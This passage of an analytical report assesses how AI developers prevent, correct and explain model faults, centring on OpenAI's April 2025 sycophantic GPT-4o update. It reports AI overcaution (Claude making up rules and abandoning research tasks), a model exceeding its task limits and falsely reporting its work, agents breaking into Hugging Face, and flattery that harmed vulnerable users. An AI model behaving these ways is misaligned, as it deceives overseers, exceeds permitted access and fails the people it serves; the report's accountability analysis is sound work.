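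OpenAI's update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of reward. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before, after collecting them for a couple of years. A new source of reward influences what the model learns, which is a reason to inspect an update more closely even if its other changes look minor. OpenAI may well have sincerely thought this update was small.

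The defence is stronger when it comes to the testers. Staff who judge by feel will sometimes be uneasy about a model that turns out fine, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty updates and 40% of the sound ones. After a warning, the probability of a serious fault is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = 20\%$$

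so four warnings in five would be false alarms. A manager who stopped every launch on that basis would hold back many good updates.

OpenAI then let the A/B result outweigh the warning, which was a mistake if the warning was about flattery. If a flattering model is twice as likely as a sound one to do so well with users, the good result raises a 20% probability of a fault to 33%. If flattery makes no difference to approval, the probability stays at 20%. The result would be reassuring only if flattery lowered users' approval, and Sharma and colleagues had already published evidence to the contrary.

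The reasoning was sounder if the testers were complaining only about tone, because evidence that users like a new tone is a fair reply to a colleague who finds it grating. So the judgement on OpenAI's managers depends partly on whether anyone told them plainly that HH was sycophantic.

Even a vague warning should have led staff to consider delaying the launch, as well as going ahead or cancelling. HH was due to replace a working model, so in a week's delay users would have missed little beyond some improvements in areas such as science and coding. Staff could have spent that week showing HH bad ideas and reading its replies.

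### Unforeseeable, untested or overruled

A grader can treat the fault as unforeseeable if nobody had described the danger and no reasonable test would have exposed it. The grader should then give the fault little weight in the prevention mark and count the developer's response under correction. Little about the April update fits this description. The closest match is users' dependence on the model, which develops over weeks and can't be reproduced in a quick test. But OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists a new evaluation for it with the October 2025 update. This suggests the company could have built one earlier if it had made this a priority.

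An untested fault is one that the developer knew was possible but did not check for. It should lower the prevention mark, and by more when the danger is well known and the test is easy to run. Both were true of sycophancy, so OpenAI's mark should fall further. The mark can recover once the developer adds the test and outsiders can see what it measures and what score would stop a launch. If OpenAI had run such a test in April without a score that would stop the launch, the testers would have had a better argument, but managers could still have ignored the result.

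A developer that overrules a warning, releasing a model after somebody has reported the problem, should usually lose more marks than one that lacked a test, because adding tests won't help a company that discounts unwelcome results. The size of the deduction should depend on how specific the warning was, why managers rejected it, and whether anyone tried to settle the disagreement before launch. OpenAI says its managers rejected a vague unease because users liked the model. Employees say the warning rejected for that reason was a correct diagnosis, which would deserve a considerably lower mark.

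In April, OpenAI's managers launched HH without a finished test for sycophancy and overruled the testers' warning. They had figures in favour of HH and only the testers' impressions against it, partly because the sycophancy test was unfinished. A grader who made a full deduction for both the missing test and the overruled warning would be counting some of the same failure twice.

Deducting points for overruling expert testers also risks penalising OpenAI for employing people who noticed the fault. A company without such testers would have no warnings to overrule, so its record would show only a fault it hadn't tested for. A grader should therefore deduct at least as much from a company that has nobody in a position to object.

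## How fast, complete and voluntary the correction was

A correction mark should depend on how well OpenAI limited the harm from HH by withdrawing it after release. The company restored an older model about five days after the release began, but it waited more than three days before changing anything, and the older model had some of the same fault.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI gives most of the dates in its longer postmortem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report when the company decided to withdraw the update.

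| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 | The Decoder reports Altman's remark that the model "glazes too much" |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 | The rollback ends, after about 24 hours |

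A grader can split these days into the time OpenAI took to notice the fault, to limit it and to reverse it. It is hard to date when OpenAI noticed. OpenAI says Sunday, after two days of watching early usage and user feedback. But the Model Behavior team had raised the flattery before launch, and Altman's remark included a promise of a fix, according to The Decoder. The company seems to have planned smaller repairs at first, since The Decoder reported that it was soon working on short-term fixes, with some due that day and more over the week. So OpenAI probably already knew about the flattery and spent much of the weekend deciding how serious it was.

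OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of the decision. It says this removed much of the harm, but gives no measurements. It began the rollback the next day and spread it over 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Monday, staff gathered in what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call an impromptu war room to find out what had gone wrong, which suggests that they improvised at least the search for the cause.

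How much each delay mattered depends on how many users had the update at the time. Suppose the release ran from noon on Thursday to noon on Friday, the prompt changed at midnight on Sunday, and the rollback ran from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday. Suppose also that the share of users with the update, $s(t)$, rose and fell steadily. Total exposure, counted in days on which everyone had the update, is then

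$$E = \int s(t)\,dt = 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4$$

Three of those four days came before the prompt change. A 12-hour rollback would have cut total exposure by only about 6%, while taking every step a day earlier would have cut it by 25%. The Future of Life Institute's question about restoring a model within 12 hours therefore covers the delay that added least to exposure in April.

A slower release would have helped far more than a faster rollback. If OpenAI had limited the update to a tenth of ChatGPT's users until Monday, it would have cut exposure by 90%. That group would still have included about 50 million people a week, which is surely enough to produce complaints.

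The figure of 500 million weekly users also allows a rough estimate of how many people got the update. Someone who opened ChatGPT on one random day a week had about a four-in-seven chance of using it while the update was live, so the update reached between 290 million and 500 million people, minus those who had chosen another model. Most of them probably came to no harm. But OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same was true in April, roughly 200,000 to 350,000 of the people who got the update showed such possible signs. This estimate is shaky because OpenAI took its sample months later, when a different model was the default.

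OpenAI had no good way to find users in distress at the time. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company depended on healthier users to report the problem.

### The version OpenAI restored

In its first post, OpenAI told users they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". The company did not name the version, and published accounts differ on which one it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, which OpenAI had released in late March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, names a version from November 2024 but gives no source.

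The evidence suggests that OpenAI restored the March version of GPT-4o, not the November one. OpenAI's release notes list updates to the model on 27 March and 25 April, with none in between. In the 29 April entry, the company says it has reverted "the most recent update", and undoing only that update would restore the March version. Going back to the November version would also have removed the January update, which had extended the model's training data by seven months.

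The November date may come from how OpenAI labels models for outside developers. In the forum thread *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?*, one user thinks the March version never became a dated model that developers could select. Someone looking through the dated versions for GG could then have picked November's by mistake. A forum user's recollection is weak evidence, but if it is right, outside researchers also had no fixed copy of the restored model to test.

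OpenAI's choice to restore GG matters because GG was also sycophantic. Before the rollback began, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

GG's predecessor may also have had the fault. Altman received the puzzling emails from enthralled users in March, and GG came out on March 27. Unless all the emails came in the last five days of the month, some concerned an older version.

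In OpenAI's defence, going back one version is a sensible emergency measure. GG had been running all of ChatGPT a few days earlier, so engineers knew it worked at that scale. An older version might have brought back other faults that later updates had fixed. The company also told users it was testing further fixes, so it did not present the rollback as a complete fix.

The further fixes were slow. Between the rollback and the launch of GPT-5 in early August, the release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o, a new instruction in May to help it generate images. OpenAI may have made other adjustments without listing them. On the public record, though, GG remained the default for about 100 days, compared with the equivalent of four days for HH. If the harm from flattery is proportional to its strength and to how long the model is in use, GG would have done as much harm as HH over that period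 with only 4% of HH's excess flattery.

Nobody has published a measure of how much GG flattered users, so this sum cannot show that GG did more harm than HH. Still, there are reasons to worry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died, though it is unclear how many were using GG. After the parents of one teenager sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a weakness that withdrawing HH would not have addressed.

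Two days after the rollback, Fortune (2025) reported researchers' view that small, targeted changes might help a little, but that fully fixing sycophancy would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models. A grader can therefore credit OpenAI for removing HH promptly and still conclude that it had corrected only the most obvious part of the fault.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

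GPT-5 was a more substantial correction. OpenAI made it less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to challenge delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, a member of the team, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found it much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people's feelings of addiction to chatbots.

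When OpenAI gave a ChatGPT account GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from that account with no notice period, as Willison recorded at the time. Thousands of users reportedly complained. On 8 August 2025, Altman told them on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, GPT-4o was available to all paying users by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

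This reversal was a fast response to users, and it put a less safe model back into service. The users' complaints were reasonable. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some had built their work around GPT-4o, and that Altman conceded that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. Losing the model overnight could also harm people who had come to treat it as a friend. But OpenAI could have met most of these complaints by giving users a few weeks to adjust, and it instead kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months.

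The August protest also shows why a grader should not treat responsiveness to users as a sign of safety. A company that reverses a decision whenever enough people complain will sometimes make its product more dangerous. Listening to the loudest users made ChatGPT safer in April because they hated its flattery. In August the loudest users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some of them presumably had the strong attachment to the model that OpenAI's researchers had begun to treat as a warning sign.

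OpenAI did reduce the risk from bringing GPT-4o back. Its release notes for 3 October 2025 describe a router that detects signs of acute distress and passes that part of the conversation to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user has selected another non-reasoning model. A user in crisis who had chosen GPT-4o should have received a reply from the safer model. The router would have done less for someone who calmly became convinced, over several weeks, that he had made a world-changing discovery.

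Meanwhile, commercial pressure worked against the correction. In October, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and he circulated goals that included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. Altman also announced that month that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is still several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast recording with Altman, one of the hosts said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. This time OpenAI went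 ahead with the removal despite the protests.

A grader should be cautious about counting the retirement as a safety measure. OpenAI cited low usage as the reason, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept GPT-4o available to outside developers. Apps built on the model could therefore keep flattering users after it was removed from ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since become more practised at retiring models. In November 2026 it gave users about a month's notice that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Some users called the decision painful and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), but OpenAI had not reversed the decision by early December. A month's notice is considerate when a company retires a model to free up computing power, but it would be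 far too long if the model were encouraging people to stop their medication. A promise of plenty of notice therefore needs an exception for safety.

### Other companies' reversals

The GPT-4o rollback was only partly voluntary. No authority had ordered it, but Georgetown Law writes that the model's harmful behaviour forced OpenAI to act, and VentureBeat describes growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. The table compares the rollback with other cases in which a company reversed a release or a decision about one.

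| What the company reversed | Who found the fault | What prompted the change | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users | Public ridicule | The rest of Gemini, with no images of people for about six months |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers before launch, then users | Public ridicule | An earlier version that also flattered users |
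| OpenAI: o4-mini update, June 2025 | Automated monitoring | The company's own decision | The previous o4-mini |
| OpenAI: removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users who missed it | Protests by customers | GPT-4o alongside GPT-5 for six months |
| xAI: Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Users and the people in the pictures | Public outrage and government pressure | Image generation, with limits that left gaps |
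| Anthropic: hidden limits in Fable 5, June 2026 | Users and researchers | Criticism | Blocks that users can see |
| Anthropic: access to Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | A government order | Older models, then Fable 5 with new guardrails |
| OpenAI: planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The company's own tests | The company's own decision | GPT-6 Astra, already in service |

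Google's case is the closest to OpenAI's. Gemini had produced historically absurd pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, because Google had tried to make its pictures of people more varied without allowing for requests where variety made no sense. After users mocked the results, Google switched off images of people and left the rest of Gemini running. This correction was more complete than OpenAI's because no version of the faulty feature stayed in use. It was also easier, since pictures of people were less essential to Gemini than the default model was to ChatGPT.

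xAI made a weaker correction to a more serious fault. Users were getting Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. One of the company's early steps was to restrict image generation on the social network X to paying customers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but left the model able to make them. It later blocked more of these requests, although the Future of Life Institute's evidence describes the limits as leaving gaps. Speed would be a misleading measure here, because xAI's first change came fairly soon and did little.

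### Anthropic's two reversals in one week

Anthropic reversed itself twice within days of releasing Fable 5. The model launched with hidden limits on requests for help developing advanced language models, such as work on training pipelines or AI chip design. When a request triggered these limits, the company could alter the prompt or steer the model's behaviour without warning the user. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic estimates that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

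Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on 10 June 2026, two days after introducing them, and now tells users when it blocks a request or sends it to another model. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at the company, later said that concealing the limits had been wrong, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). The change fixed the problem for people who objected to the secrecy, but researchers who objected to the limits themselves gained mainly an explanation for the refusal.

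The secrecy did lasting harm to users' trust. In November, users again complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Arbus denied any sabotage and blamed excessive caution, saying the model makes up rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too strictly. Anthropic's own tests give his account some support. Mythos 5.2, a close relative of the public model Fable 5.2, stopped without running the experiment in 63% of moderately complex sessions on open-ended research tasks. But Anthropic has already restricted one model without telling anybody, and a user whose project stalls cannot easily tell whether the model is overcautious or deliberately restricted.

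By contrast, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US government order. The order barred the company, with immediate effect, from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government was concerned about a way of getting round safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

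Anthropic added new guardrails, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after users had been without it for 19 days. The suspension was as fast and complete as a correction can be, but it provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's willingness to withdraw a model, because the company thought the order was mistaken. It shows that Anthropic could cut off every user of its newest model on a Friday night. A grader could count that towards the company's technical ability to respond and leave it out of any judgement about its priorities.

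### Cases from autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the best evidence that the company has become more willing to act on bad test results. According to PCWPlus' *Az OpenAI lefújta a ChatGPT új verziójának kiadását, mert az megtévesztően viselkedett*, a Hungarian news report, Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had exceeded the limits of its assigned tasks and falsely reported its work. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had launched HH because the figures looked good and only the testers objected. GPT-6.1 had failed tests, which made the decision to drop it easier to defend inside the company.

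No member of the public used GPT-6.1, so the decision to drop it belongs mainly under prevention. OpenAI disclosed the decision under some pressure, confirming it to Reuters after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. In November the company began releasing GPT-6.2 models. A grader would want to know how they did on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, since dropping a release only helps if the next one is better.

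In October OpenAI released an update with almost the opposite purpose to HH's. GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, now gives shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version makes more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the model from August. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version's score. If the old version's was similar, the drop is a little over twice its standard error and probably not just noise. On the harder of OpenAI's health tests, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

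OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but they make it harder to claim that the update corrected a fault. The company measured the loss in accuracy but published no comparable figure for the reduction in flattery. Free users, by far the largest group, may have received a model that is less likely to praise a bad decision about their health but more likely to get the medical facts wrong. A correction mark based only on sycophancy would leave out the loss in accuracy.

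Anthropic went further than any of these reversals when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which it announced on 30 November. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). Because neither a fault nor an order forced the delay, it was about as voluntary as a safety measure can be. It was not a correction, though, and it is hard to score because outsiders do not know what schedule the company would otherwise have kept.

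### Forced and cosmetic corrections

A correction is *forced* if the company would not have made it without outside pressure, and *cosmetic* if it leaves most of the fault in place. A grader should judge these separately, because a forced correction can protect everyone, as the Fable 5 suspension did, and a voluntary one can achieve very little.

Whether a correction was forced matters mostly for predicting what the company will do next time, since withdrawing a model protects users equally whatever the motive. Outsiders may not notice the next fault, and users would then depend on the company's own habits to protect them. The o4-mini rollback is the better evidence of those habits, but the April decision is also some evidence. OpenAI chose a full withdrawal within three days of the release reaching everyone, when it could have kept adjusting the system prompt and waited for the mockery to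 fade.

The best way to detect a cosmetic correction is to run the prompts that exposed the fault on the replacement model. OpenAI had HH, GG and the January version in April 2025, so it could have run the prompts about the soggy cereal café and the abandoned medication on all three and published the comparison in its postmortem. If GG had praised the café nearly as warmly as HH, the rollback would have looked much less impressive.

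What each company gave up is also informative. Google went without a popular feature for half a year. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the improvements in maths and coding, and accepted some flattery as a result. That trade may have been defensible for most users, but OpenAI did not tell them about it and described the restored model only as more balanced.

Finally, a correction has to last. A grader looking at OpenAI in May 2025 would have seen that the company had found, withdrawn and explained a faulty update within about a week. By mid-August, the grader would also have seen OpenAI replace GPT-4o with a safer model, then restore GPT-4o for paying users a few days later.

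## What a public postmortem should contain and how published ones compare

Much of what outsiders know about the April 2025 fault comes from OpenAI's own posts, including most of the timeline, the list of checks and the admission about the testers. A grader therefore has to judge how accurate and complete those posts are, because an error or omission can distort the marks for both prevention and correction.

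### Seven criteria

According to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on running large online services, the company's engineers commonly write a postmortem when one of them has to roll back a release, or when monitoring fails and a person has to discover the problem. OpenAI's April update would have met both conditions.

In a later chapter with the same title, Google compares a bad postmortem with a good one for the same accident. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when part of the process failed, so they ran it again. The second run produced an empty list of machines, which the software treated as "no filter", and within minutes the software had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The bad postmortem gives no figures except how long the problem lasted, proposes to "make humans less error-prone", and came out four months late. The good one appeared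 within a week, measured the damage, and gave every task an owner, a priority and an end point that somebody could check, such as an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines disappears. Google had a similar accident three years later and says the completed tasks made it much less damaging.

Google's guidance provides most of a checklist for AI developers. A public postmortem should contain:

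- a timeline of when the fault began, when staff noticed it and when they ended it
- the cause, in enough depth for another developer to avoid it
- the reasons the checks failed
- who decided to release the model, and on what evidence
- the scale of the harm, in numbers
- commitments with dates and somebody responsible for each
- verification by people outside the company.

A developer can say who made a decision and still follow Google's rule that a postmortem should blame nobody, by stating which role approved the release and what evidence that person had, without giving a name. Google's reason for the rule is that people who fear public shaming hide facts. If an executive demands to know why nobody listened to the person who saw the problem coming, Google suggests asking instead which warning signs staff dismissed and why.

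Senior engineers at Google review the company's postmortems, without outside verification. That works when the readers are colleagues, but the public has less reason to trust an internal review. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed a stricter approach on 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. They would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the misbehaviour goes away.

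METR was thinking of AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, but retraining the April update without the thumbs signal would also show how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### OpenAI's two posts on the April update

The table applies these criteria to OpenAI's short first post and its fuller postmortem of 2 May.

| | Short post | Postmortem of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "Last week", with no dates | Day by day, from release to rollback |
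| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal |
| Why checks failed | Nothing | No sycophancy test, and an A/B test that measured the wrong things |
| Who decided | Nothing | "We", because trial users liked the model |
| Scale of harm | ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users | No figures |
| Commitments | Four steps, undated | Six changes, undated |
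| Outside verification | None | None |

The short post was adequate as a first notice, and OpenAI published its full account within a week of the rollback. Google values promptness because people imagine their own explanations while they wait for one. But the short post's promises of "refining" OpenAI's training, "building" guardrails and "expanding" evaluations were weak, because nobody can tell when such tasks are finished. Google objects to tasks that begin with "Improve" for the same reason.

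The postmortem of 2 May is strongest on why the checks failed. OpenAI explained what each check had missed, disclosed the testers' unease and described the launch as "the wrong call". Another developer could learn from this without knowing anything else about OpenAI. OpenAI also admitted to communicating badly. It said it had not announced the change proactively, and had put too little in its release notes, because it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle". That description is a little odd, because Altman had told his followers on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality".

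The postmortem is less candid about the restored model, because it leaves out that this version also flattered users.

The postmortem's biggest gap is the scale of the harm. Google says an informed estimate is better than no number at all, and OpenAI could have made one cheaply. To estimate a share $p$ of flattering conversations to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs a random sample of about

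$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

conversations. If the true share was around 5% and a margin of one percentage point was good enough, about 1,800 conversations would have been sufficient. A second sample from the previous version would have shown how much worse HH was. Somebody would have had to define flattery and judge each reply, and the result would not have revealed how many people acted on bad advice. Even so, outsiders would have had something better than screenshots. OpenAI made an estimate of this kind later in 2025, when it sampled conversations for signs of psychosis and emotional attachment.

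### Two accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH's over-the-top validation and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true. If testers recorded their findings in a form or a summary, they might have left sycophancy out of it even though they had discussed it at length on Slack. OpenAI says in the same sentence that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which may include the discussion on Slack. But most readers of that sentence would conclude that the testers had noticed something odd without recognising what it was, which is false if the employees are right.

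Timing could also explain some of the difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before they describe the launch decision, but they do not say when staff opened it. If staff opened it to discuss GPT-4o's flattery in general, it would be weaker evidence of a warning about HH.

The postmortem team may not have known about the channel, since it had only a few days to investigate. Google recommends that everyone involved in an incident help write the postmortem, because one team working alone can overlook important causes.

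Both sides' accounts are open to bias. The employees spoke to reporters months later, when they knew how the launch had turned out, and people often remember their doubts as clearer than they were. OpenAI had an incentive to make those doubts sound vague, because overruling a precise warning looks worse than overruling a vague feeling. Three employees described the channel, but only one team member reported what the team disliked about HH, so a grader can be more confident that the channel existed than that anyone put the complaint in those terms before launch.

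The two accounts also differ slightly on the cause. The postmortem attributes the problem to several changes, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found a single cause, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The company may have learned more after 2 May, in which case it should have updated the postmortem with the firmer finding.

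The accounts agree that staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch, that some testers disliked HH, and that managers released it because trial users liked it. A grader without access to OpenAI's records can still rely on those points. It is unclear whether anybody told those managers that HH was sycophantic, though a few dated messages would probably settle it. The Future of Life Institute could ask for them in its next company survey, and plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o could ask a court to order OpenAI to produce them.

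Until then, the grader can put a number on the uncertainty. Suppose overruling a vague warning costs a developer one point and overruling a specific one costs three, and the grader thinks there is a 60% chance that managers received a specific warning. The expected deduction is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$$

points. If the grader publishes this reasoning, OpenAI can get the deduction reduced by releasing messages that show the warning was vague.

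The dispute should also lower the postmortem's grade. OpenAI's admission was persuasive partly because it made the company look bad, and admitting that testers had correctly identified the fault would have made it look worse.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI gave no deadlines for its promises, so a grader can't mark any of them as late. The grader has to decide what would count as keeping each promise and then look for evidence.

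OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results look good. Its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with this promise, but that model had failed tests, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would block a launch on its testers' unease alone. Outsiders can't reliably count launches cancelled for that reason, because the cancellations might never become public. OpenAI could solve this by publishing, for each launch, which role approved the model's behaviour and whether any tester objected.

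OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It has extended its testing in the related area of emotional reliance. This testing was a research project in April 2025 and a listed evaluation that October, and OpenAI says it was a routine part of launches in 2026.

A grader should look for a published sycophancy score and the score that would stop a release. When OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT in October 2026 to make it less flattering, it gave no figure for flattery. The company may have tested for it, but readers could not check whether the update had achieved its main purpose.

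OpenAI wrote that it planned to introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", in which interested users would try a model before launch. "In some cases" makes this promise almost impossible to break, so a grader should leave it unmarked until OpenAI identifies a launch that had such a phase and says what it changed as a result. Volunteers may also be poor judges of flattery, since people who sign up to test a chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do.

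There is better evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to announce updates proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Its release notes for May 2026 describe even a change in writing style. The results it published for a new model in October 2026 included several that were worse than the old model's. It is harder to establish that OpenAI has announced every update, because users may not notice the ones it doesn't mention. Outsiders could check by sending ChatGPT the same few hundred prompts every week and comparing any sudden change in its answers with the release notes.

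OpenAI clearly kept one promise from its short post, to let users choose among several default personalities. By November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users could pick options such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This is a doubtful remedy for sycophancy, because the people most attached to a flattering chatbot can choose the friendliest setting.

### xAI's explanations for Grok

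xAI had to explain two failures of its chatbot Grok within two months in 2025. After an update on 14 May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised extra checks so that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) quotes this explanation and asks which checks xAI actually introduced. The lawmakers who signed it apparently could not tell from the company's public statements.

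Calling a change unauthorised also explains little. It suggests that someone broke a rule, but a useful postmortem would explain why the system let the change reach the public. Google tells its engineers to fix systems rather than try to change people's behaviour, which is less reliable.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI's statement about this was much more specific. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok. These instructions affected how Grok interpreted posts on X and remained live for 16 hours. xAI said that it had removed the old code, redesigned the system and begun publishing the new system prompt on GitHub. Its statement is as precise as OpenAI's postmortem about the timeline and the immediate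 cause.

But xAI had also made a deliberate change a few days earlier. Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The failure was an engineering slip if the outdated instructions alone caused the posts, but it was partly the result of a deliberate decision if the new instruction contributed. xAI could test this by giving Grok the same posts to answer under each set of instructions and publishing the replies.

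Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders check it, but that would not have been enough in July. Grok's instructions were already public that weekend, and according to xAI, the trouble came from additional instructions that other code had added. To catch a similar fault, outsiders would need to see everything the model receives, not just the published file.

The July failure also raises doubts about the promise xAI made in May. Either the new review did not cover the code that inserted the instructions, or it did and the reviewers let the change through. When an incident resembles an earlier one, Google advises engineers to ask whether the tasks set after the first incident took too long or were the wrong tasks. The lawmakers asked similar questions, including whether tests before either update had shown signs of trouble.

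### Anthropic's postmortem of three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how much a developer can disclose about the scale of a failure. Three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse in August and early September 2025, and the postmortem dates each bug and its repair. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a flaw in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and it could make the model skip the most likely next word.

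Anthropic also reported that about 30% of people who used its coding tool during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The gap between 0.8% and 30% is a good reason to give the scale of a fault in both requests and people. If each message independently has a probability $p$ of going wrong, somebody who sends $n$ messages will meet the fault at least once with probability

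$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If every message had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 messages. The real pattern was less even, because the share of misrouted requests changed over time and a user sent to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. A developer that reported only the 0.8% would have made the fault sound trivial.

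Anthropic was also frank about its checks. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests and had not connected a surge of complaints on 29 August with the change it made that day.

The postmortem did less well on commitments. Anthropic had already added a test for unexpected characters, but it gave no dates for running quality tests continuously or building better debugging tools. It most wanted to dispel the suspicion that it reduces the quality of its models when demand is high, but it named no outside reviewer, so readers have to take its word that it never does this. Anthropic did keep one small dated promise. On 12 September it said in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice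 about the incident, that a postmortem would follow the next week, and it published one on 17 September.

Anthropic's failure was easier to explain than OpenAI's. Its engineers could trace each bug to a particular change and undo it, whereas the flattery in OpenAI's model came from several training signals working together. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have released the bugs over a colleague's objection, so the company had no embarrassing decision to explain. A grader should therefore not conclude from Anthropic's more detailed postmortem that it is the more honest company. The comparison does show that a developer other than OpenAI considered it safe to publish figures on how widespread a problem was.

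### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in

By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting a serious incident very differently. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. It added dated updates to the same page, so readers could follow how the account developed, and published a full technical report on 26 August.

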